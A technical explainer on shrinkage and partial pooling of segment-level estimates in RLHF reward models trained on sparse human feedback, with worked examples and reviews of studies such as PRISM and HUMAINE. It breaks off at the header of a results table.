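# Shrinkage of segment-level estimates in reward models trained on sparse human feedback

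## Reward models, sparse feedback and the three ways to pool it

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, the reward, which should reflect how much people would like the response. Developers train it on human judgements and then use it to train or steer a language model. The judgements come from particular people about particular prompts, and some groups supply thousands while others supply a handful. Shrinkage is a statistical method that moves the estimate for a group with little data toward the estimate from everyone's data. It moves the estimate less as the group's own data grow.

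### From human judgements to a reward

Reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides this procedure into three steps. Developers first teach a language model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, and finally adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher rewards. Developers can also use a reward model without the last step, by drawing several responses to one prompt, scoring them all and keeping the best to show to the user or use as a training example.

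The usual raw material is the comparison. A person sees two responses to the same prompt, A and B, and picks one. To turn picks into rewards, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds of preferring A to B equal the difference of their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Zermelo introduced the formula in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) recount in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If one leads by 2, its chance is 88%. Training minimises the log loss, which for one comparison is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). This loss is 0.69 when the two rewards are equal, 0.13 when the chosen response leads by 2, and 2.13 when it trails by 2, so confident mistakes dominate the total. *From Approximation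 to Emergence* (2026) describes this training as logistic regression on reward differences. The reward model is normally a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, r.

A single comparison shows only which of two responses one person preferred on one occasion. It does not show whether both were good or both were bad, because adding a constant to every reward leaves all the preference probabilities unchanged. The constant can differ between prompts, since people only compare responses to the same prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration (whether predicted probabilities match observed frequencies) and the behaviour it produces downstream, rather than treating the raw score as an absolute quantity.

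Comparisons are also noisy. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, reports that its labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Agreement would be about that high if labelers split 84% to 16% on every comparison, so a lone dissenting vote is common. Most comparisons in that project had only one labeler, so there is no way to tell a mistake from a stable difference in taste.

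Some projects collect ratings instead, such as a score from 1 to 5 for each response. A developer can train the model to predict the rating directly, or pair a higher-rated response with a lower-rated one and apply the log loss above. According to Lambert, common practice is to train on relative judgements and keep ratings as metadata. Unlike comparisons, ratings record how high or low a rater scores each response, so they can reveal a rater who marks everything harshly. However, one rater's 4 may not mean the same as another's.

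### Segments, and how thin their data get

A segment is any unit with its own feedback and its own estimate. It can be a single rater, a demographic group such as women over 55 in one country, or a set of prompts, such as everything in Swahili or every question about abortion. The InstructGPT reward model had 33,000 training prompts, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that over 96% of the data was English. If that share held for the reward model's prompts, fewer than about 1,300 were in all other languages combined.

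Researchers built the PRISM dataset to avoid this kind of narrowness, but it still has little data per segment. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*) recruited 1,500 English-speaking participants, born in 75 countries, through an online platform. Each participant filled in a survey about their background and values, then talked with some of 21 language models. Up to four models responded to the opening prompt, and the participant rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a hidden score from 1 to 100. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, offering two responses at every later turn. The researchers asked each person for six conversations: two on any subject, two touching on the participant's values and two on something controversial. The resulting dataset contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated responses.

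That is an average of 5.3 conversations for each person recruited. The ratings yield more pairs than that, up to about 45 per person, because four responses to one prompt make six pairs. But those six pairs aren't independent, since they share a prompt, a rater and the rater's mood at the time. The InstructGPT researchers had the same problem when their labelers ranked four to nine responses at a time. When they shuffled the resulting pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. For most purposes, a PRISM participant contributes closer to five observations than to 45.

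Grouping people by country helps only somewhat. The United Kingdom and the United States each had a sample of 300, matched to the census on age, ethnicity and gender. This leaves roughly 900 people for 33 country-specific studies, or about 27 people and 145 conversations each. When Kirk and colleagues clustered the opening prompts, 70% of them fell into 22 topics. If 70% of a typical country's conversations were spread evenly over those topics, each topic would have four or five.

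With so little data, real differences are hard to tell from chance. The model mistral-7b ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than overall, and llama-7b ranked seven places lower in Asia. These shifts may reflect regional taste or only who happened to sign up, since randomly drawn samples of 100 people also disagreed a good deal about which of the top ten models was best.

### Five raters against the majority

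Suppose a reward model has to score responses A and B to a prompt, and 70% of all raters prefer A. One segment has five raters, and all five prefer B.

Complete pooling uses one estimate for all segments. The builder takes the segment's preference for B to be 30%, the same as everyone's, and sets r(A) − r(B) to 0.85. An ordinary reward model does this by default, because its loss has no term for who made the judgement. If the segment does differ, the estimate is wrong, and collecting more data from the general population won't correct it. "Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback", the InstructGPT paper, suggests that labelers from a minority group might be given more weight when the text disproportionately affects that group.

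Complete pooling can also fail when every rater is consistent. If three equally large groups rank three responses as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, a limit of the Bradley–Terry model that Fang and colleagues discuss. The best fit gives all three responses the same reward.

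With no pooling, each segment's estimate uses only that segment's data. If all five votes in a segment favour B, the estimate is 100%, and no finite reward gap minimises the log loss because a larger lead for B always lowers it further. Yet a segment with the same preferences as everybody else would still produce five votes out of five for B with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. A builder with 1,000 such segments should expect two or three of these misleading results by chance, and they are the ones that will stand out. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, name sparse data as a central obstacle to separate reward models, because one individual's preference data may be too limited to support an accurate model.

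Partial pooling takes a weighted average of the segment's own estimate and the shared one. It works like adding imaginary raters who vote like the general population. If ten are added to the segment's five real votes for B, with three choosing B and seven choosing A, B has eight votes out of fifteen, and its estimated share shrinks from 100% to 53%. With two imaginary raters the estimate would be 80%, and with 40 it would be 38%, which puts A back in front. The response the segment is estimated to prefer therefore depends on the strength of the pooling, and the right strength depends on how much segments truly differ and how noisy the segment's own estimate is.

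There is little direct evidence from people on how much complete pooling worsens a model's responses. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants two years later for blind conversations with four models. One model was trained on everyone's pooled PRISM preferences, and another added a learned vector for each user. Participants preferred both to an off-the-shelf model, but the personalised model had only a marginal advantage over the pooled one.

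On average, this result favours complete pooling, but it has a few limitations. The personalised model built each user's vector from components shared by all users, so it was already a form of partial pooling, and the experiment included no model without pooling. The researchers also trained the language models directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. As Kirk and colleagues point out, different people ask different things, so even a pooled model can learn some differences between users from the prompts alone. That helps with segments of prompts, but not when two people ask the same question and want different answers.

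### Bias, variance and Stein's result

Bias and variance describe the errors in the five-rater case. Bias is the difference between the true value and the average estimate we would get if we repeated the data collection many times. Variance is how widely the estimates scatter around their own average. The mean squared error, which is the average squared distance from the truth, equals the bias squared plus the variance. Park and colleagues frame the choice between shared and separate reward models in these terms. A shared model introduces bias because preferences differ, while training separate models increases variance because each has less data.

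The table shows the mean squared error in estimating the share of a segment that prefers B, when the segment has five raters and 30% of the general population prefers B. Partial pooling uses the ten imaginary raters.

| True share in the segment | Complete pooling | No pooling | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 0.003 | 0.046 | 0.006 |
| 60% | 0.090 | 0.048 | 0.045 |
| 90% | 0.360 | 0.018 | 0.162 |

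For the segment at 35%, either form of pooling is far better than relying on five votes alone. At 60%, partial pooling is slightly better than no pooling. At 90%, partial pooling is nine times worse than no pooling, because shrinkage typically makes estimates for unusual segments less accurate. Nobody knows in advance which row a segment belongs to.

One might conclude that shrinking is a gamble on segments being alike. Charles Stein showed in 1956 that, for the total error, it need not be. Take three or more unknown means, each measured with independent, normally distributed noise of the same known variance. The obvious estimate of each mean is its own measurement. Stein proved that some other rule has a lower expected total squared error whatever the true means are, and in 1961 he and Willard James published a simple one: pull every measurement toward a common point, by a fraction that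 the measurements themselves determine. (If the common point is the average of the measurements instead of a value fixed beforehand, the result needs four means.)

Shrinkage helps because noise makes the measurements spread more widely, on average, than the true values do, and pulling them inward corrects for the excess. When the measurements lie very far apart, noise can explain only a small part of the spread, so the shrinkage rule hardly moves them.

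The guarantee covers only the total error, so some individual estimates get worse, and one can't tell which without knowing the true values. It also applies only to rules that use the data in the right way to set the amount of shrinkage. The ten imaginary raters in the table apply a fixed amount, which would raise the total error if most segments resembled the bottom row. Reward models don't meet Stein's conditions exactly either, because votes are yes or no and some segments have a hundred times more of them than others. His theorem is a good reason to expect gains from shrinkage across many segments, but it doesn't guarantee them for any particular reward model.

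Herbert Robbins supplied the other half of the idea in the 1950s with empirical Bayes, which estimates the distribution of true values from a set of cases and then applies it to those same cases. In the 1970s, Bradley Efron and Carl Morris interpreted Stein's rule as empirical Bayes and made it famous with a baseball example. They took 18 players' batting averages after 45 at-bats in the 1970 season and shrank them toward the group's average. The shrunken averages predicted the rest of the season better than the raw ones did. According to Swarthmore College's description of the data, the selection deliberately included Roberto Clemente as a presumed outlier.

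### Why a penalty in training acts as a prior

Imaginary raters are convenient for one pair of responses. In a neural network, a ridge penalty has the same effect. The segment gets its own parameter d, the amount by which its log-odds for B differ from the shared value, and the training loss includes an added term λd². Without this term, the five unanimous votes would drive d to infinity. The penalty stops d from growing once a further increase would add more to the loss than better predictions would remove.

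The penalty λd² is equivalent to a prior belief about d. The log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the votes, and the penalty is, apart from a constant, the negative logarithm of a normal density centred on zero with variance 1/(2λ). Minimising their sum therefore finds the most probable value of d, given the votes and a shared prior under which most segments lie near the common value. A larger λ corresponds to a narrower prior and a stronger pull toward that value. The result doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is. The pull is toward the common value only because the penalty applies to the segment's departure from it. An ordinary penalty on all of a network's weights pulls those weights toward zero instead.

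In the five-rater case, the shared log-odds for B are −0.85. With λ = 0.5 (a prior variance of 1), training gives d = 1.60 and an estimated preference for B of 68% in the segment. With λ = 2.5 (a prior variance of 0.2), it gives d = 0.57 and an estimated preference of 43%, so the reward model ranks A first even though all five raters chose B.

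## Choosing the segments and checking that they differ

In the five-rater example, the parameter d described one segment that was given in advance, but someone building a reward model has to choose the segments. The model can have a separate d for each rater, age group or kind of prompt, or for several of these at once. If the chosen segments don't differ in anything the reward model predicts, their parameters will only fit noise, and shrinkage can at best remove the error this adds.

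### What each choice assumes

| Segment | Assumption | Data needed | Estimate for a newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater | A person's departures from the shared value carry over between prompts and between days | A stable identifier for each rater, with enough judgements under it | The shared value, until the person gives feedback |
| Demographic group | Members resemble one another more than they resemble other people | Raters' answers to background questions | The group's value, if the person states their group |
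| Prompt type | People judge different subjects by different standards, but agree within a subject | A way of sorting prompts | The value for that type of prompt |

Identifiers have to stay the same across sessions, and not every dataset has them. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) presents a method for correcting each rater's scores after training, but HelpSteer2, a public set of rated responses, doesn't identify its annotators. Raj therefore couldn't estimate anything about them and treated the five rated qualities, such as helpfulness and verbosity, as if they were five raters. PRISM does have stable identifiers, which let Kirk and colleagues match returning participants to their learned vectors in PRISM-X. Developers can easily store a pseudonymous identifier with every judgement, but they can't reconstruct one later.

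Segments can also be nested, so that each smaller unit belongs to one larger unit, as raters belong to countries. A rater's estimate then shrinks toward the country's estimate, which in turn shrinks toward the estimate for all raters. This helps if raters from the same country are alike, and checking whether they are requires enough raters per country.

In a crossed grouping, no unit contains another. Everyone has an age, an ethnicity and a political affiliation, and any combination can occur. HUMAINE, a ranking of 28 language models by 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, uses this structure. In Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, the advantage of language model A over language model B for one participant is:

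(θ_A − θ_B) + (1/√3) × (u_A − u_B), where u = u_age + u_ethnicity + u_politics

Here θ is a language model's general standing and each u is an adjustment for one of the participant's groups. The factor 1/√3 keeps the sum of the three adjustments on the same scale as a single adjustment. Because the adjustments are added, older Republicans get the one for older people plus the one for Republicans. The formula has no extra term for being both, so it misses any effect specific to that combination.

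Adding group effects takes much less data than estimating every combination of groups separately. HUMAINE has 22 groups, which form 96 combinations of country, age, ethnicity and politics. The study collected about 24,000 comparisons, or 250 per combination on average. Its 28 language models make 378 pairs, so separate estimates for every combination would have had less than one comparison per pair on average.

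### Scale use, preference and noise

Suppose one rater scores response A at 40 and everyone else scores it at 70. That rater may mark everything harshly, may dislike this kind of response, or may have clicked carelessly. Each explanation needs a different correction.

Scale use concerns how a rater turns an opinion into a number. A simple model of a rating is

rating = α_j × r(x, y) + β_j + noise

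where r is the shared reward for response y to prompt x, β_j is rater j's offset (a harsh rater's is low) and α_j is the slope (a rater who uses only the middle of the scale has a small one). When the same rater compares two responses, the offset cancels, and a positive slope never changes which response scores higher. A builder who trains only on comparisons therefore doesn't need to correct for harshness. By the same argument, correcting a rater's offset and positive slope can't improve pair accuracy, as Raj points out.

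People with different preferences rank the same responses in different orders. If one person prefers short answers and another prefers long ones, no single r can rank responses correctly for both. A segment's own reward estimate should capture this kind of difference.

A rater is noisy when their choices don't reliably follow their preferences. This can be modeled in Bradley–Terry by multiplying the reward gap by a factor c_j, which is smaller for noisier raters. With the earlier gap of 0.85, the average rater (c = 1) chooses A 70% of the time, compared with 60% for a rater with c = 0.5 and 85% for one with c = 2. This kind of noise can bring A's share close to 50% but not below it, so it can't explain a reliable majority for B in a segment. Five votes are too few to establish such a majority.

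These three kinds of difference are harder to separate in data than in the formulas. In comparisons, an erratic rater looks the same as one with weak preferences. In ratings, a rater with unusual tastes will have a shallow slope because their scores don't follow the shared reward, and a builder may mistake this for cautious use of the scale.

Repeated judgements help, because a rater who has a preference should make the same choice again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which concerns how language models use stored information about a user, raters judged 75 comparisons again in a later session and chose the same side in 68.0% of them. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one response "much" better and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly" better.

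Self-agreement limits how accurately any personalised reward model can predict a rater's choices. If we treat the two sessions as independent draws and ignore ties, 68% agreement means that even a perfect model of each rater would predict at most 80% of their choices. With only 75 comparisons, the true agreement could be from about 57% to 79%, so the limit could be between 69% and 88%. OpenAI's InstructGPT labelers agreed with *one another* at about the same rate on different material, so disagreement between two raters is weak evidence that they want different things.

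Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, distinguish answers from people who have no opinion, opinions that people make up on the spot, and answers that reflect how someone read the question. Repeating an item exposes only the first, and rewording it exposes the second. But a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will pass both tests. If the builder gives that rater a separate estimate, they will mistake a different reading of the instructions for a difference in values. The remedy is a clearer question, but finding such cases takes several items that measure the same quality.

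Noise does not always average out, either. In experiments on PRISM and on PluriHarms, a set of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that a rater's labels also shift with working conditions. If all the raters in one country worked late shifts, for instance, researchers could mistake the effects of fatigue for a national preference.

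### Looking for individual preferences

Do raters in the available datasets differ enough in their preferences for separate estimates to help? The most direct test comes from Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*. Their method splits each user's reward into a part that everyone shares and a part that belongs to the user:

r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀ V (w̄ + δ_u)

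Here e(x, y) is an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers that an existing reward model computes for a prompt and response. Each of the K columns of V is a direction in the embedding space along which responses can be better or worse. The weights w̄ apply to the whole population, and δ_u is user u's deviation from them. Weights can be negative, so one user can reward what another penalises. This method builds on LoRe, which allows only non-negative weights that sum to one.

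Training leaves the existing reward model untouched and fits V, w̄ and every δ_u together, by minimising

average log loss over all pairs + λ_pop ‖V w̄‖² + λ_δ × (average over users of ‖V δ_u‖²)

The first penalty pulls the population's reward toward zero, which limits overfitting but doesn't make users more alike. The second penalty works like the λd² of the five-rater case, with the population's reward as the shared value. A builder can adjust the two penalties separately.

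The split makes it possible to test how much the individual deviations contribute to pair accuracy. After training, one sets every δ_u to zero, measures accuracy again, and attributes any drop to the deviations.

Eldagla and colleagues used two datasets of human preferences, Community Alignment and PRISM. Community Alignment has about 15,000 participants from five countries. They kept its English conversations and users with at least 50 usable pairs, then drew 200 of those users, who had a median of 225 pairs each. They set aside 20% of the conversation turns for tuning and another 20% for testing. Splitting by turn keeps pairs that share a prompt and responses together, so the model can't score well by memorising responses. For PRISM they used the dataset's published split, with 1,029 users and a median of only 15 test pairs each.

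On Community Alignment, the original reward model ranked 64.0% of the test pairs correctly, and Reward Basis Decomposition improved on this by 3.0 percentage points. Setting every deviation to zero changed the accuracy by −0.0007 ± 0.0019, or about six pairs in 9,010. The whole improvement therefore came from the shared part. (The ± figure is the variation across settings of K and random seeds. It doesn't include the chance that 200 other users would give a different result.)

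The deviations did not help at any penalty strength the researchers tried. With no penalty, they contributed −0.0012 ± 0.0024, and their contribution stayed within noise at every strength up to 16. The tuned value of λ_δ was 10, the largest in the grid they searched, but it is unlikely to have hidden a benefit by flattening the deviations. Even the 37 users with at least 250 pairs gained nothing from having their own terms.

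On PRISM, the researchers scored each user's test pairs with the reward fitted to that user, then with the reward fitted to another user chosen at random. Accuracy was about the same in both cases, as it was on Community Alignment.

They also tested the case shrinkage is meant for, a new user with little feedback. They fitted the shared part on 140 Community Alignment users, froze it, and learned only a deviation for each of 60 other users.

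| Pairs from the new user | Shared part only | With the user's own deviation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 points |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 points |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 points |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 points |

The shared part beat the original reward model by 2.9 points on these people, almost exactly the same margin as on the users who supplied the training data. Complete pooling was the best policy for these people at every amount of data tested.

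### Planting a difference to see if the method finds it

A result of zero can mean that users don't differ or that the method can't detect their differences. To tell these apart, Eldagla and colleagues planted differences between users and checked whether Reward Basis Decomposition recovered them.

The first control used 60 artificial users. Each liked some of ten qualities and disliked others, and all judged responses from the same pool of 1,200. At least two users made opposite choices on 37% of the distinct response pairs. On one split of these data, a single reward fitted to everyone ranked 52% of test pairs correctly, while a user's own reward ranked 91% correctly. Over four random seeds, a user's own reward was on average 40 percentage points more accurate than another user's.

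The second control changed the real PRISM data. The researchers took the differences between the embeddings of chosen and rejected responses, removed any preference along one direction, and added an artificial preference that pointed opposite ways for the two groups of users. With 15 pairs per user, accuracy rose from 54% without the added signal to 83% with it. PRISM's small amount of data per person therefore does not by itself explain the absence of a benefit, at least for differences as large as the planted ones.

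But the planted differences were very large. The weakest signal in the PRISM control had half the median length of a real embedding difference. If a real difference were spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions, each dimension would carry about 1/64 of its length, and the planted signal would be about 32 times as strong as that. This is a rough comparison because real embeddings aren't so even. The artificial users were also perfectly consistent, and the researchers dropped pairs on which a user was nearly indifferent. Real raters with 68% self-agreement would be much harder to learn from.

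Both controls also planted the preference in the embedding, so they can't show whether the embedding retains the features of a response that people disagree about. It may not, because it comes from a reward model trained to output one score for everyone, and such training does little to preserve those features.

Eldagla and colleagues similarly caution that their controls don't rule out individual preferences that are weaker or that the embedding represents differently. Their result concerns what their method can recover from these data. Even among the artificial users, the method matched only about half to their own planted preferences.

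Eldagla and colleagues also weaken some of the earlier evidence for personal reward models. They could not reproduce accuracies as high as those LoRe published. In LoRe's released code, they found that the preprocessing stored each chosen response as plain text but each rejected response as a list, so brackets and quotation marks appeared only on the rejected side. A model could identify the preferred response by its punctuation, even on held-out data, because the test pairs had the same flaw. Once both sides had the same format, test accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the original reward model. Eldagla and colleagues report that LoRe's authors, in private correspondence, attributed the discrepancy to this bug.

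### Age in HUMAINE and six traits in PRISM

HUMAINE gives a different impression. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two anonymous language models side by side, for at least three turns. The participant then picked a winner or declared a tie, overall and on four narrower qualities. Petrova and colleagues ranked the 28 models across all participants and within each group, then measured how far each model's rank in a group differed from its overall rank. The average shift was 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups.

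Mistral's magistral-medium-2506 came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among those aged 55 and over, it came fifth in the United States and tenth in the United Kingdom. Older participants also declared ties slightly more often overall, at 12.5% compared with 9.7% for the youngest.

Many of the lower-ranked language models were statistically indistinguishable, so a tiny change in score could move one several places. Chance alone would shift ranks somewhat in every group. But the groups had similar numbers of comparisons, so chance is unlikely to explain why splitting by age shifted ranks about twice as far as splitting by ethnicity.

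HUMAINE ranks language models and does not train a reward model, so it can show that older people on average liked one system more than younger people did, but not that adding an age term to a reward model would better predict people's choices. Participants also chose their own topics. If older people asked more about health and one language model was good at health questions, that model would rank higher among older people even if everyone judged health answers alike. A pooled reward model could learn that difference from the prompts.

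Demographic traits were much worse predictors of how PRISM's raters use the scale. Raj estimated a slope and an offset for each of 1,394 participants and ran an analysis of variance, which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. He tested age, gender, region, education, political orientation and English fluency. After he corrected for testing many relationships at once, only the relationship between gender and the offset remained statistically significant, and gender accounted for 1.8% of the variation in offsets.

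Raj estimates that raters' true offsets had a standard deviation of about 11 points on the 100-point scale. If the sample were half women and half men, a 1.8% share of the variance would mean that women's and men's average offsets differed by about 3 points. Correcting for gender and the other traits would leave nearly all the variation in harshness. The rater is therefore the right segment for scale use, so anyone who trains on ratings needs stable rater identifiers.

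### When separate estimates do help

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of learning preferences, from one pooled reward model to a separate model for each user, on three datasets. Two have artificial users. P-SOUPS uses personas with deliberately opposed preferences, such as for expert or simple language, and Personal-LLM uses eight existing reward models. The third, TL;DR, has judgements of Reddit post summaries by the five human annotators who had judged the most.

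Personalisation helped more when users disagreed more. At least one user dissented on every P-SOUPS comparison and on 49% of those in TL;DR. In TL;DR, the majority's choice matched each annotator's 81% to 87% of the time, which left little for a personal model to add. Nearly all the methods performed about equally well on TL;DR, but the gap between them was large on P-SOUPS. Across the study, the gap reached 36% where users strongly disagreed. The best method on all three datasets combined a learned vector for each user with a shared reward model, and it beat separate models by up to 6%.

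Personal-LLM shows that a separate reward model can help a user who often disagrees with the majority. One of its eight users agreed with the majority on only 33% of comparisons. The pooled reward model failed for that user, a separate model succeeded, and the method with the best average succeeded only partly, which is the pattern we would expect from partial pooling.

Dong and colleagues describe the room for personalisation as the gap between a lower bound, the pooled model's accuracy, and an upper bound, how consistently users agree with themselves. This gap is the most that personalisation could add, since a better pooled model would close part of it for everyone. The artificial users in P-SOUPS and Personal-LLM are perfectly consistent, so the gap is larger there than it would be with real people. The three datasets they use also have thousands of comparisons per user, far more than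 PRISM or Community Alignment.

### Why these results are compatible

HUMAINE and Eldagla and colleagues' study measured different things, which may be why age groups appear to differ in the first and users do not in the second. Suppose 75% of younger people and 65% of older people prefer response A. With 2,000 comparisons from each group, the 10-point gap is about seven standard errors, which is strong evidence that the groups differ. A reward model that ignores age predicts 70% for both groups, while one with an age term predicts 75% and 65%. Both models rank A first for both groups, so their pair accuracy is identical. It would change only if a segment's preference crossed 50%. The age term improves log loss by about 1%, from 0.611 to 0.605.

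A real difference between segments can therefore leave pair accuracy unchanged. Eldagla and colleagues judged the deviations by accuracy, so we can't tell from their result whether individual terms would have improved the predicted probabilities. Their model also had no terms for age or any other group. A tendency too weak to estimate from one person's 15 pairs may be easy to estimate from 2,000 people who share it, so a group term might have helped on PRISM where individual terms did not. None of the studies described here tested this.

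Raj's result also fits, because he studied how raters use the scale. PRISM's raters can differ a lot in harshness, but each rater's harshness cancels when that rater compares two responses. Dong and colleagues found large benefits with artificial users who disagreed consistently and supplied plenty of data. On real judgements, they found little benefit, as did Eldagla and colleagues, and the personalised model in PRISM-X had a small advantage.

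Differences may be larger between whole populations of raters. Eldagla and colleagues fitted a shared reward to PRISM and applied it to Community Alignment, where it ranked 59.8% of pairs correctly. The shared reward fitted to Community Alignment itself ranked 70.5% correctly, and the original reward model 63.6%. But the two projects also differed in their prompts, responses and procedures, so differences in taste may explain only part of this gap.

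For a new dataset, the present evidence favours starting with coarse segments and adding finer ones only when held-out data support them. Comparing a segment's own reward with another segment's takes little compute, and the comparison should include log loss as well as accuracy. To interpret a finding of no difference, one can plant artificial preference differences of several sizes, including the smallest that would matter in use, and flip enough of the artificial labels to match the raters' measured self-agreement. If the method misses the smallest planted difference that would matter, its failure to find a real one is not a reason to pool the segments.

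## Computing how much weight a segment's own data receive

Adding ten imaginary raters moved the five-rater segment's estimate to 53%, and adding forty moved it to 38%, but both numbers of raters were arbitrary. The right number depends on two variances. The sampling variance V is the squared standard error of the segment's own estimate, and the between-segment variance τ² measures how much the true values differ between segments. Together they determine the shrinkage weight ω, the share of the final estimate that comes from the segment's own data.

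### The weight with the smallest expected error

Let θ be a segment's true value, y the estimate from its own data and μ the mean of all segments' true values. Suppose that y is right on average and scatters around θ with variance V, and that θ varies around μ with variance τ². Partial pooling estimates θ as ωy + (1 − ω)μ. The error of this estimate is

ω(y − θ) + (1 − ω)(μ − θ)

To get the expected squared error, square this and average it over segments and over repeated data collection. The cross-product averages to zero as long as the noise in y is unrelated to the segment's true value, which leaves

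expected squared error = ω²V + (1 − ω)²τ²

The first term is the variance of the estimate, and the second is its squared bias averaged over segments. The derivative with respect to ω is 2ωV − 2(1 − ω)τ². Setting it to zero gives

ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

Substituting this back into the expected squared error gives ωV, which is smaller than both V and τ². For example, if V = 0.08 and τ² = 0.108, the expected squared error is 0.080 using the segment's data alone and 0.108 using the shared mean alone. The best weight, 0.57, reduces it to 0.046.

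The weight doesn't have to be exact. Moving ω away from its best value by δ adds (τ² + V)δ² to the error. In this example, a weight that is off by 0.1 increases the error by 4%, while one that is off by 0.4 increases it by 65%.

This derivation averages over segments, whereas Stein's guarantee holds for any fixed set of true values. When segments have very different sampling variances, a rule can't have both that guarantee and sensible weights. Morris and Lysy (2012) explain in *Shrinkage Estimation in Multilevel Normal Models* that a rule with the guarantee would then have to shrink noisy estimates less than precise ones. The formula for ω shrinks noisy estimates more, because it assumes that the segments' true values come from a common distribution. Its expected error is below V for every segment only when averaged over that distribution.

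Morris and Lysy apply this kind of shrinkage to the success rates of heart bypass surgery at 31 New York hospitals, whose sampling variances differ by a factor of more than 20. One hospital, with only 67 operations, scored 2.07 below the state average, with a standard error of 2.78. Their method moved its score 93% of the way to the average, leaving it 0.15 below.

### The same weight from Bayes' rule

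Now suppose also that the noise in y and the true values are both normally distributed. The distribution of true values, with mean μ and variance τ², is the shared prior. By Bayes' rule, the probability density of θ after seeing y is proportional to

exp(−(y − θ)² / (2V) − (θ − μ)² / (2τ²))

The exponent is quadratic in θ, so this posterior distribution is also normal. Completing the square gives its mean and variance:

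posterior mean = (y/V + μ/τ²) / (1/V + 1/τ²) = ωy + (1 − ω)μ

posterior variance = 1 / (1/V + 1/τ²) = ωV

Precision is the reciprocal of variance. The posterior precision is the sum of the data's precision and the prior's, and the posterior mean weights the data and the prior in proportion to their precisions.

Under normality, no rule has a lower expected squared error than the weighted average of y and μ given by ω. It is still the best weighted average without normality, but a different kind of rule might do better. For instance, if segments fell into two separate clusters, it would make more sense to pull each estimate toward the nearer cluster than toward a mean between them.

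Medical researchers use the same model to combine studies, treating each study as a segment, and call it the normal-normal hierarchical model. *Bayesian random-effects meta-analysis using the bayesmeta R package* (2017) describes software that fits the model and reports the shrunk estimates.

Writing this as a penalty makes it easy to lose the dependence on V. *Empirical Bayes for multiple sample sizes* (2017), a tutorial on ranking films by their ratings, suggests choosing the estimates that minimise the sum of (θ − y)² + λ(θ − μ)² over all groups. With a single λ, every group gets the weight 1/(1 + λ), regardless of how many observations it has. Reproducing ω requires setting λ to each group's own V/τ². The ridge penalty in the five-rater case doesn't have this problem, because the log loss there is a sum over individual votes and so grows with the amount of data.

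### Six segments worked through

Suppose a builder wants to know how strongly six segments prefer a direct answer to a hedged one. The log-odds estimated from each segment's own comparisons are 0.9 (400 comparisons), 0.5 (200), 0.2 (100), 0.6 (50), −0.4 (20) and 1.2 (10). A log-odds of 0.9 means the segment prefers the direct answer 71% of the time, and −0.4 means 40%.

We can estimate V from Fisher information, the standard measure of how much information each comparison provides. The reciprocal of the total approximates the variance of an estimate when there are enough data. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) gives the formula for a Bradley–Terry reward model. When the only unknown is one log-odds, each comparison contributes p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the direct answer. This is at most 0.25, when p is 50%. With n independent comparisons, the total is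 at most 0.25n, so V is at least 4/n.

The approximation is good for moderate preferences. At a log-odds of 1, the exact V is 5.1/n rather than 4/n. For segment 6, evaluating the exact expression at the segment's own estimate raises V from 0.40 to 0.56, which would lower its weight from 0.21 to 0.16. But an estimate from ten comparisons is a poor basis for calculating its own standard error. Evaluating p(1 − p) at the shared mean instead gives V of about 4.3/n for every segment here. Either way, *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter* (2020) notes that treating the sampling variances as known is commonly only an approximation.

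The between-segment variance, τ², is 0.108 and can be estimated from the same six segments. Its square root is 0.33, so about two thirds of segments should have true values within 0.33 of the mean.

The shared mean also has to come from the data. A segment's own estimate differs from μ both because the segment is different and because its data are noisy, so its variance around μ is τ² + V. The most precise average weights each estimate by the reciprocal of that variance:

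μ = Σ [y / (τ² + V)] / Σ [1 / (τ² + V)] = 17.14 / 33.58 = 0.51

Each segment's weight and shrunk estimate then follow. For segment 4, the weight is ω = 0.108 / (0.108 + 0.08) = 0.57, and the shrunk estimate is 0.57 × 0.6 + 0.43 × 0.51 = 0.56.

| Segment | Comparisons | Own estimate | V | ω | Shrunk estimate | Standard error before | Posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
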